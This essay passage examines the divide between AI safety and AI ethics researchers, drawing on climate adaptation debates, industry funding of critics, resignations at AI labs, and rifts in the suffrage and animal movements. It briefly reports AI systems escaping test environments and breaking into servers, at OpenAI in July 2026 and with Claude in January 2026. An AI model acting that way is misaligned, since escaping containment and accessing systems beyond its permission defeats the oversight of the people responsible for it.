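Some philosophers doubt that present harm and catastrophe are separate subjects. The philosopher Toby Ord has described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, adds a second possibility. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until something it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

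She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices have given criminals a way in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organize a joint response, so regional conflicts grow into wars. No single AI system in the story intends or controls the outcome.

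Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that today's societies are far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global crisis. The pandemic's spread shows that a collapse could spread too, but not that it would be permanent, and the world did recover from COVID-19. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but doesn't explain how anyone would recognize the critical threshold. So her scenario is no less speculative than a machine takeover, even though each of its ingredients already exists in some form.

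If she is right, work on disinformation or surveillance is also work on preventing catastrophe, and the distraction claim is much weaker. She calls the strict separation of social and existential risk "epistemically unsound". She wants regulators to combine central control of the most advanced systems with a network of bodies that monitor accumulating damage in each sector.

But her argument doesn't resolve the factual dispute. An ethics researcher can accept the accumulative hypothesis and still think superintelligence is a fantasy, while a safety researcher can accept it and still think a takeover is far more likely. Her argument also values preventing present harm because such harm could bring society nearer to collapse, a reason many ethics researchers would find beside the point. They think a wrongful arrest is wrong because of what it does to the person arrested. Kasirzadeh also notes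 that not all social risks have existential implications, so harm to a small group could still get the lowest priority.

### Adapting to climate change or preventing it

The distraction claim itself has a precedent in climate policy. The two main ways to limit the damage from climate change are *mitigation*, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and *adaptation*, which means preparing for the effects, for instance with sea walls, better water management or drought-resistant crops. Policymakers in the 1980s regarded adaptation as an important option, but for much of the following two decades advocates of mitigation treated it as close to taboo.

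Critics of climate adaptation feared that people who expected to cope with a warmer world would stop trying to prevent it. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that relying on adaptation was a "kind of laziness" and showed an "arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute recalled in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that people thought adaptation "meant giving up on mitigation efforts".

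The best-known attack on the taboo is *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature* by four science policy scholars. They gave three reasons why the taboo could not last. First, past emissions had made some warming unavoidable, and cuts would take decades to have a noticeable effect. Second, people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as building on exposed coasts. Third, poor countries, which would suffer most, were asking for help with adaptation, including in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

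Pielke and colleagues then reversed the distraction claim, arguing that an obsession with emissions diverted attention from the main causes of the harm. In the Philippines, they wrote, officials worried about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year while largely ignoring groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. They also cited an estimate that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7%.

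They also identified a mechanism unrelated to public opinion. The UN climate treaty counts only responses to human-caused warming as adaptation. Countries therefore didn't qualify for help against floods they would have suffered anyway, and the treaty's funds favoured projects with global benefits over those with local benefits. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, had already argued that this definition created a bias against adaptation.

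Gore later reversed his position, telling *The Economist* in 2008, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention" (Pielke 2008, *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*).

Experiments have since given little support to his original fear. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) had participants read an article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to reduce emissions, as protection against drought, or simply as more efficient. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the others, and were more willing to subsidize the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this benefit, but neither experiment found that talk of adaptation reduced support for cutting emissions. *Public support for climate mitigation and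 adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026) found support for both kinds of policy in a survey of 27,910 people in nine European countries.

### What the climate dispute predicts for AI

The climate dispute suggests that surveys are the wrong place to look for evidence that one concern distracts from another. Carrico and colleagues found that hearing about one response to climate change doesn't make people care less about the other, and ten years later Hoes and Gilardi found much the same for the dangers of AI. If talk of AI catastrophe does crowd out attention to present harm, the effect is more likely to show up in legal definitions, grant eligibility rules and conference agendas. A safety law that applied only to the largest models, for example, would leave out most of the software that decides who gets a loan or welfare benefits, even if every legislator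 who voted for it cared about bias.

It also suggests that a taboo can fade without the neglected side getting the funding it needs. Adaptation has been respectable since about 2007. Yet Watkiss, Butera and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptation finance gap* that international public finance for it in developing countries fell from $28 billion in 2022 to $26 billion in 2023, against estimated needs of $310–365 billion a year by 2035. According to Carbon Brief, rich countries' total climate finance rose in 2023. This doesn't prove that the money went to mitigation instead, since sea walls in poor countries earn investors little and rich governments may prefer projects that also benefit themselves. But AI ethics researchers shouldn't expect funding just because safety researchers stop competing with them or start speaking kindly of their work.

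The resemblance is weaker in other respects. In climate policy, the people trying to prevent a future catastrophe at first accused others of distracting from it, whereas in AI the accusation comes mainly from those concerned with present harm. The reasoning also differs. *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) describes the worry that adaptation would make climate change look manageable and so weaken the will to prevent it. The AI dispute has no equivalent worry that a fairer hiring algorithm would make people relax about superintelligence. The AI claim is about limited attention, which makes it closer to Pielke and colleagues' complaint about the Philippines than to Gore's.

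Adaptation and mitigation also address the same floods and droughts, so each makes up for shortfalls in the other. A city with good sea walls suffers less if emissions stay high. Work on biased software and work on loss of control do not overlap in this way, except perhaps on Kasirzadeh's view, in which fairer systems might make society a little more resilient.

Most importantly, the climate scholars on both sides accepted that people were warming the planet. Pielke and colleagues argued for adaptation because some of that warming could no longer be prevented. Gore could therefore come to support adaptation without changing his mind about the climate. Many AI ethics researchers would have to accept that an AI catastrophe could happen before they could support work on it.

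## What changes when critics depend on the industry they criticize?

Hardly any of the scholars who argued over climate adaptation worked for an oil company. In AI, many of the people who warn about the technology work for the companies building it, and many others depend on grants from people who got rich from those companies. Scott Alexander described this arrangement by imagining a "fossil fuel community" of oilmen and environmentalists.

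Critics can depend on the industry in several ways, some more constraining than others. An employer has the most power, because it can dismiss critics and decide what they publish. A company that gives a professor a grant usually can't stop a paper, but the professor may hope for another grant. Conference sponsors have less influence over any one person. Some researchers who would refuse a company's money still need its computing power or access to its unreleased models. When philanthropists give away fortunes they made from AI, the companies may have no say in who receives the money.

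### Ethics researchers and Big Tech

In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru to withdraw *Stochastic Parrots* or remove its Google authors' names. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if they weren't met she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, while Gebru says it fired her. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

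The paper appeared a few weeks later at FAccT. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) had pointed out that Google sponsored the conference in each of its first three years. In March 2021 the organizers suspended the sponsorship, saying that keeping it would not be in the community's best interests. Luke Stark, an AI ethics researcher at a Canadian university, turned down a $60,000 Google award in protest.

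Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla also tried to count academics who had taken money from Big Tech, in which they included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among professors with at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, they could establish the funding of 33. Of these, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. The total rose to 32 (97%) when they also counted graduate fellowships from the companies and past jobs or internships there.

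The ethics researchers were no more dependent on company money than their colleagues, although people often cite these figures as proof that industry has captured AI ethics. By the Abdallas' count, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had also taken company money directly, which is the same 58%. The sample is also small, comes from four rich universities, and leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose funding was unclear.

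Ethics researchers have probably become less dependent on industry since then, partly against their will. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta cut or closed ethics teams between late 2022 and late 2023. Gebru started DAIR with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations and two other donors. In October 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to give the public more influence over AI. This money still has some ties to industry, because one of the ten is the Mozilla Foundation, and Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

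### Safety researchers and the AI companies

Many of the best-known safety researchers work for AI companies and depend on them for computing power as well as salaries. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had been "struggling for compute", as Lawfare recounts. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

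Nonprofit research groups offer an alternative, but they have industry ties too. Their largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gave more than $205 million for work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2017 Coefficient gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

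METR, a nonprofit that tests new models for dangerous abilities, depends on AI companies for access to their models, though it takes no payment from them for these tests. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the leading companies.

Much larger sums may be coming. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings will create the world's largest charitable organizations.

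The founders have not set this money aside for AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for some of it. But just 1% of the founders' pledge would be more than five times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in nearly two years.

No one could enforce the pledge, which Anthropic describes as voluntary and revocable in its own stock market filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Anthropic also matches its employees' donations by up to three to one. The value of all this giving depends on the share price (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

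A safety nonprofit that counts on these gifts would have a financial interest in Anthropic's success even if nobody at the company tried to influence it. AI safety has lost a donor to a market crash before, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its founder's Future Fund left grantees without money it had promised them.

Nobody has counted the two communities' ties in the same way, but AI safety seems clearly the more dependent of the two:

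| Form of dependence | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Company teams, several of which have closed | Large teams at the leading AI companies |
| Grants | Common among professors: 58% in Abdalla and Abdalla's count | Some company grants, but no comparable count |
| Conference sponsorship | Google, Microsoft and Facebook at FAccT's early meetings | No conference of its own, but NeurIPS has similar sponsors |
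| Computing power | Seldom essential for audits and social research | Essential for many experiments |
| Access to models | Products on the market are often enough | Often needs unreleased models or company records |
| Philanthropy from AI wealth | A small share so far | The main support of many nonprofits |

### How dependence shapes research

A company can influence research without ordering anyone to lie. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies intend to distort research, but they think the incentives distort it anyway. For instance, they suspect that company money has helped turn fairness into a mathematical problem, because such problems have technical solutions.

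Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a similar complaint about his own field. According to Transformer, he has called the surge of interest in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks may be wrong about the value of the research. Google DeepMind had reduced some of its work on the subject by late 2025, so the companies don't all push researchers in the same direction.

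Publication review gives employers more direct control. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects. A former OpenAI employee described its review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who mostly commented on how a paper would look. He added that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. If he is right, a count of the papers that OpenAI blocked would miss most of the effect, because it would leave out the projects people avoided.

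Researchers outside the companies may worry about losing access. After OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. It could hardly have done this without OpenAI's cooperation. An evaluator who needs to be invited back has an obvious reason to be tactful, although readers can't tell from the published reports how often this affects what evaluators write. The Abdallas describe the same problem for ethics researchers, who often can't examine a system that a company treats as a trade secret.

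Both communities have a word for what companies gain from these arrangements. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the expert group that wrote the European Union's AI ethics guidelines, dismissed them as "ethics washing". A few years later, people in AI safety began to complain of "safetywashing", which usually means using safety research to make a company look responsible, or presenting ordinary AI progress as progress on safety.

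Richard Ren and colleagues, some of them at Hendrycks's center, tested the second of these in 2024. They compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability. A company could therefore advertise a model as safer when it was mainly more capable.

Transformer makes a broader charge of safetywashing, saying that AI company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the dangerous technology before someone worse does. But the leaders would behave much the same way if they believed everything they said. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report on Coxon's resignation, calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody thinks they can stop alone.

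### Speaking up or leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and press for change, which he called *voice*. Complaints are more effective when the people making them could leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organization loses its best critics.

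Hirschman noted that people who leave an organization can still be affected by the harm it does to the public. A customer who switches brands is rid of the bad product, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. As the policy becomes more dangerous, an official may become more convinced that they must stay to prevent something worse.

AI companies faced a series of departures and complaints in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He worked on training models, not on a safety team. According to Stanciuc, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower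 Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his shares would have vested.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, spoke out publicly without resigning. He replied that "Jacob is correct here", put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Other employees of AI companies were already complaining in private. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, says an Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that Coxon had only made public "what we've all been saying". About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google said that staff had organized through encrypted chats and private dinners, and that some had urged executives to pause development.

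On 3 October David Robinson announced that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken". OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

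Days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three said the firings, and OpenAI's statements about them, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. In Hirschman's terms, such a firing turns voice (speaking up from inside) into exit (leaving), and makes voice riskier for everyone who remains.

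Coxon's exit drew far more public attention than the private complaints did. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic could presumably replace one researcher, so the pressure came from the attention rather than the loss of his work.

Earlier exits seem to have had less effect. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders "for quite some time" before he left, according to Fortune (2024), and his departure led to the loss of the Superalignment team he had wanted the company to strengthen. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left that October, and Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health, left a year later. Gizmodo lists both in its report on the departure of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

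Leike went to Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. Moving to a more careful rival is close to the kind of exit Hirschman thought could discipline a business, because a company that loses good people to a competitor has reason to improve. But if the danger comes from the race between the companies, a researcher who changes employers may just speed up a different competitor. Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both.

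### Bengio's call and the case for staying

Yoshua Bengio (2026) told researchers at the leading companies that it was time to leave in an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of releasing the next model. He admitted that he had once minimized the dangers because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

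Bengio also grants the best argument for staying, that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Much of the evidence about dangerous behaviour by AI systems came from company staff. For example, outsiders might never have learned of Claude's break-in of January 2026 if Anthropic's employees had not gone through its records. Balesni was working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor what AI systems do, which is hard from outside.

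The other argument for staying is that if everyone who prioritizes safety followed Bengio's advice, the remaining staff would on average worry less, and they would decide whether a model was ready. Bengio doesn't really answer this. He may think it matters little, since he regards the present safety efforts as too weak to change the outcome.

Hirschman was sceptical of insiders who overestimate their influence. He cited an observation by James Thomson, a former White House official, that the administration gave each colleague who doubted the Vietnam War the role of official dissenter. These dissenters could speak freely and felt they had done their duty, but everyone else had learned to discount what they said. Coxon noticed something similar at the AI companies, where people had accepted that the race would happen and tried to do their own part as safely as possible.

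An insider may have self-serving reasons to stay and still be right. It would help to know whether insiders' objections have ever changed a decision to release a model, but companies seldom publish that. OpenAI paused training around the time Robinson left, but it is unclear whether its safety staff influenced the pause. People who spent a long time raising objections internally are best placed to judge whether doing so works, and some have concluded that it no longer does. Brundage, for instance, explained that he could be "more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

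Bengio's letter also asked readers to join organizations like LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero that month. This funding gives researchers an option that doesn't depend on AI companies or fortunes made from them, but one institute can't employ everyone who might want to leave.

### Tobacco, bioethics and the Sierra Club

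Critics in other fields took money from the industries they studied before critics of AI did. Abdalla and Abdalla compare AI with tobacco. In 1954 cigarette companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protect public health, and they set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council could point to $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The lawyers who often chose the projects wouldn't fund any that accepted that smoking was dangerous, and they favored studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

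The tobacco case supports the claim that money can steer a field without anyone falsifying a result, since much of the council's research was good. It is weaker evidence of what AI companies intend. Historians know the cigarette companies' motives from internal documents released in lawsuits, and the Abdallas acknowledge that nothing comparable exists for Big Tech. They also admit that technology companies have done a lot of good, and that the harm is harder to demonstrate than a death from lung cancer.

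The tobacco analogy fits AI safety less well than AI ethics, because cigarette companies paid to create doubt about whether their product was dangerous, while AI companies employ people who say publicly that the companies' own product could kill everyone. A tobacco company would probably not have kept a chief scientist who publicly agreed with a colleague who had just quit over lung cancer.

Industry-paid bioethics is a closer match, because there too companies hired people whose job was to raise objections. From the 1990s, drug and biotechnology companies hired bioethicists as consultants and funded university ethics centers. The philosopher Carl Elliott warned that such consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". In 2000 Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, stopped its annual gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, shortly after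 the center's journal published essays critical of how doctors and patients use the drug. Elliott wrote one of the essays.

Lilly withdrew its money from its critics and FAccT turned away its sponsor, but in both cases the money became an issue only after the critics had spoken out. Bioethicists argued over whether to refuse industry money or accept and disclose it, and the field stayed together. If AI follows the same course, dependence on industry will cause arguments inside each community, such as the one between Bengio and the researchers who stay, more than it will break up either one.

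The Sierra Club, one of America's oldest environmental groups, shows that a mass movement can depend on industry too. Between 2007 and 2010 it accepted more than $25 million for its campaign against coal from people connected with Chesapeake Energy, a natural gas company, mostly from its chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The club's and the company's interests coincided because gas competes with coal, and gas-fired power stations emit about half as much carbon dioxide as coal-fired ones. But some of the club's local chapters were fighting gas drilling in their areas. Michael Brune, who became executive director in 2010, ended the arrangement and turned down roughly $30 million more. Most members learned of the donations only when *Time* reported them in 2012.

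Brune could refuse the money because the Sierra Club had hundreds of thousands of dues-paying members. FAccT could likewise afford to suspend one sponsor. A safety institute that gets most of its budget from Coefficient Giving has no membership dues to replace that money, and it will have trouble finding large donors with no stake in AI.

### Does dependence set AI apart from mass movements?

Reform movements differ in how much they depend on industry for money. The labour movement depends on it even more than AI safety does, since union members earn their living from the companies they bargain with. They can still oppose those companies because they act together and can threaten to strike. AI company employees have occasionally organised in a similar way. Google staff protested against the Pentagon drone project in 2018, and some launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, a month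 after Gebru's exit, having planned it for about a year.

The employees who organized in the autumn of 2026 were more isolated and met in secret. Many own shares that would lose value if their campaign for a pause succeeded. An Anthropic employee who wins a pause might lose a fortune and the donations it would have paid for, while electricians who strike for higher pay risk some weeks' wages.

Critics' access to what they study looks more like a difference in kind between AI and earlier industries. Anyone can test a river for pollution, and the scientists who linked smoking with lung cancer studied patients and smokers, not cigarette company files. But outsiders can study an AI company's unreleased models only with its permission. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, help only partly because the best of them are some months behind the most advanced models. The Abdallas think lawmakers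 could change this lack of access by forcing companies to let independent academics examine their systems, as some already do in other industries.

### Does it deepen the rift?

Safety researchers' dependence on AI companies gives ethics researchers a reason to distrust them. Gebru and Émile Torres already regard safety researchers as part of the movement to build AGI. The wealth from Anthropic's listing could increase this distrust. If a large share of it goes to AI safety and little to AI ethics, the complaint in the 2026 interviews with AI researchers that safety groups have more money will become more common and better founded. Ethics researchers may also distrust safety researchers who take no company money, because outsiders can't easily tell one safety organization from another.

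On the other hand, employees on both sides have the same complaints about their employers. Google said that Mitchell had mishandled company files, and five years later OpenAI said that Korbak and his colleagues had mishandled sensitive information. They all believe their employers punished them for doing their jobs. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety research, citing "pressures to set aside what matters most", and in the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). Most AI ethics researchers would share Hitzig's worry about what a company might do with things users tell it in confidence.

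Robinson has worked on both sides of the divide. Before he joined OpenAI, he co-founded Upturn, a group that works on technology and civil rights, and wrote a book about the algorithm that decides who gets a donated kidney. When Robinson resigned, Matias (2026), a Cornell researcher who studies how technology companies affect the public, wrote that people should take notice if Robinson thought a problem "too endemic to solve from the inside". This is one post by a friend, so it is only slight evidence of an alliance between the two sides. Bengio has also worked on the harms that concern each side, and in an interview with Lovely he called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

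The safety and ethics camps can unite more easily over employees' complaints than over fears about the future, because they don't have to agree about extinction to want protection for staff who speak out. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks, and listed the entrenchment of existing inequalities as a risk alongside misinformation and loss of control. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but no leading figure from AI ethics did.

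## What do rifts inside mass movements explain, and where do they mislead?

Most of the rifts people cite to make sense of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics opened inside mass movements. Four of them concern women's suffrage, animal protection, environmental justice and feminists' claim to speak for all women. Each explains something about AI, though seldom what people cite it to explain.

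On the six features that help to compare rifts, the four cases and AI look like this:

| Feature | Women's suffrage | Animal protection | Environmental justice | Feminism | AI safety and AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common origin | One association until 1869 | One loose movement | Mostly separate | Black women took part from the start | Separate |
| Who takes part | Campaigners and members | Donors, volunteers, campaign staff | National membership groups against local, church and tribal groups | Volunteers, writers, women's groups | Researchers |
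| What is disputed | Whose vote comes first | Whether to reform animal use or only end it | Who sets the agenda | Whose life counts as a woman's life | Whether one of the harms is real, and which matters more |
| Timing and proof of harm | Present, written into law | Present and visible | Present and measurable | Present | Present for one side, future and contested for the other |
| Money and jobs | Supporters | Mostly donations | Some corporate money for the national groups | Supporters | Many safety researchers depend on AI companies |
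| Shared opponent | Lawmakers | Industries that use animals | Polluters, some of whom gave to the national groups | Sexist laws and customs | AI companies, for some |

Of the five, only the AI rift involves a dispute about whether the other side's problem is real.

### Suffrage: allies who had to choose

In 1866 Elizabeth Cady Stanton, Susan B. Anthony, Frederick Douglass and others founded the American Equal Rights Association to win the vote for both women and Black Americans. In an article for History.com, Little quotes the historian Lisa Tetrault, who says there was tension "from the very beginning" over which demand came first. It came to a head when Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which protected Black men's votes but not women's. Republican leaders had concluded that the states would not ratify anything broader, according to McKivigan and Schwartz (2022), in *Frederick Douglass's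 "New Departure" in the Reconstruction Era Woman Suffrage Movement*. In *Reconstruction and the Battle for Women Suffrage*, Ellen DuBois describes how women's rights campaigners had to ask whether they must oppose an advance for former slaves in order to argue for free women.

At the association's meeting in May 1869, Douglass argued that Black people needed the vote more urgently, because mobs were hanging them from lamp-posts and nobody hunted women down for being women. Stanton objected, in openly racist terms, to letting uneducated Black and immigrant men vote before educated women like herself. Lucy Stone thought both groups had suffered beyond measure and said she would be thankful if anybody got "out of the terrible pit". Douglass asked the meeting to welcome the amendment as "the culmination of one half of our demands", but the members refused. Within days Stanton and Anthony founded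 the National Woman Suffrage Association. Stone and her allies soon set up the rival American Woman Suffrage Association.

The suffrage movement split because lawmakers would grant one demand but not both. In Häggström's model of attention, this is the case where the total is fixed, so one side's gain is the other's loss. AI policy sometimes works like that, as when summit organizers have four sessions to fill. Often it doesn't, and President Biden's 2023 order dealt with both bias and dangerous capabilities. The suffrage case can therefore help explain why the AI quarrel flares up over particular letters and summits, but not the underlying distrust, which comes largely from disagreement about whether one of the dangers exists.

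Douglass's 1869 speech resembles the AI ethics position in putting people in immediate danger first. But he had supported votes for women since 1848 and was asking women to wait, whereas Emily Bender thinks AI safety researchers are working on a fantasy.

### Why reunion is the wrong forecast

The suffragists' reunion in 1890 doesn't show that AI safety and AI ethics will reconcile, because much of the suffragists' original quarrel ended with an event outside their movement. The states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment in February 1870, so nobody had to decide any longer whether to support it. By October Douglass was arguing for women's votes in his newspaper, and in April 1871 he walked to Washington's City Hall with a group of women who were trying to register to vote.

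The dispute over whether AI could escape human control has no fixed end date. New evidence can narrow it, as the break-ins of 2026 did. A catastrophe would end it, but the absence of one would not, because safety researchers could always say that the precautions had worked or that the danger was further off.

Even after the amendment was settled, the two associations stayed apart for another twenty years. Stanton and Anthony wanted easier divorce, and their rivals accused them of promoting "free love". According to *Suffragists Unite* (Lange, 2015), suffragists tried to mend the split from the start, but nobody succeeded until Stone's daughter, Alice Stone Blackwell, negotiated the merger. By then many younger members cared little about the old differences. Similarly, doctoral students in AI who were still at school when the pause letter appeared may not feel bound by the insults their supervisors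 exchanged. But AI safety and AI ethics grew up separately, so there would be no earlier movement to reunite.

People who cite the merger as a happy ending also tend to leave out how Black suffragists fared. According to New York Heritage, the vote increasingly became the movement's single issue, and suffragists pandered to racism to win over Southern states. State and local branches could exclude Black women, and some did. The National Park Service's *African American Women and the Nineteenth Amendment* recounts that in 1895 Anthony asked Douglass, by then an old friend, to stay away from the convention in Atlanta because his presence on the stage would offend the hosts. The merger reconciled two groups led by white women, but Black suffragists, whose rights had been at the center of the original quarrel, were worse off in the united association.

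Any plan to unite the AI safety and AI ethics communities deserves scrutiny, because prominent researchers on both sides could agree on a joint agenda that suited their funders and still neglect, for example, the badly paid workers who label training data.

### Animal protection: can reformers and radicals divide the work?

Animal campaigners agree that animals on factory farms suffer but disagree about what to ask for. Gary Francione, an American law professor and abolitionist, wants people to stop using animals altogether. He coined the name "new welfarists" for those who share that aim, or something close to it, but campaign for better treatment in the meantime.

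Francione rejects the division of labor that seems obvious to an outsider, in which reformers win what they can this year and abolitionists keep the final aim in view. In *A Short Essay on the Meaning of "New Welfarism"*, a post on his website, Abolitionist Approach, the second of his six principles is that abolitionists should never promote welfare reforms. He argues that campaigners who demand better treatment tell people, whether they mean to or not, that using animals is acceptable under the right conditions. In 2005 the philosopher Peter Singer and most of the large American groups publicly praised the supermarket chain Whole Foods for a scheme to label meat from better-treated animals. Abolitionist Approach's *Abolitionist Animal Rights/Abolitionist Veganism* dismisses this as "happy exploitation".

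The following year, Singer and Bruce Friedrich, of the animal rights group PETA, defended reform as the first step of a long journey. Francione (2006), in *Abolition of Animal Exploitation*, replied that the movement could not begin the journey while it was walking backwards.

Francione's critics think he ignores the harm of refusing to support reforms. Faunalytics' *Abolitionism And Welfarism* summarizes an argument that its author calls the abolitionist's dilemma. Someone who won't support a ban on cages seems willing to let hens suffer in them until abolition, while someone who supports the ban seems to accept that people may own hens. The author adds that if abolitionists think reforms cause more suffering in the long run, they should produce the evidence. In VGT's *Abolitionism versus Reformism* (2008), a campaigner complains that Francione distorted his examples, including campaigns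 against battery cages, fur farms and wild animals in circuses.

Neither side has much evidence. Weisskircher judges in *Fifty Years after Peter Singer's Animal Liberation* that state regulation has done rather little to reduce suffering, especially where most animals are. This counts against the reformers' hopes, but it doesn't show that refusing to campaign for reform would have worked better.

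AI ethics and AI safety each include both reformers and radicals, though people sometimes imagine the two communities in similar roles, with one repairing the systems on sale today and the other guarding against the ultimate danger. A safety researcher employed by Anthropic is a reformer compared with an ethics researcher who wants to ban facial recognition, while a PauseAI campaigner is a radical compared with someone who audits hiring software.

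AI ethics and AI safety work also aren't steps towards a single goal. Giving animals bigger cages is arguably a step towards abolishing cages, but making a hiring program fairer is not a step towards an AI system that people can reliably switch off.

The animal case is better at explaining why AI ethics researchers reject the role others assign them. Francione objected to the praise for Whole Foods because of its effect on shoppers, not because he doubted the campaigners' motives. Many ethics researchers object to extinction warnings on similar grounds. They think such warnings persuade investors and officials that AI companies' products are immensely powerful, even when the person giving the warning wants to stop those companies. People who believe a colleague's work strengthens the industry won't agree to share the job with that colleague.

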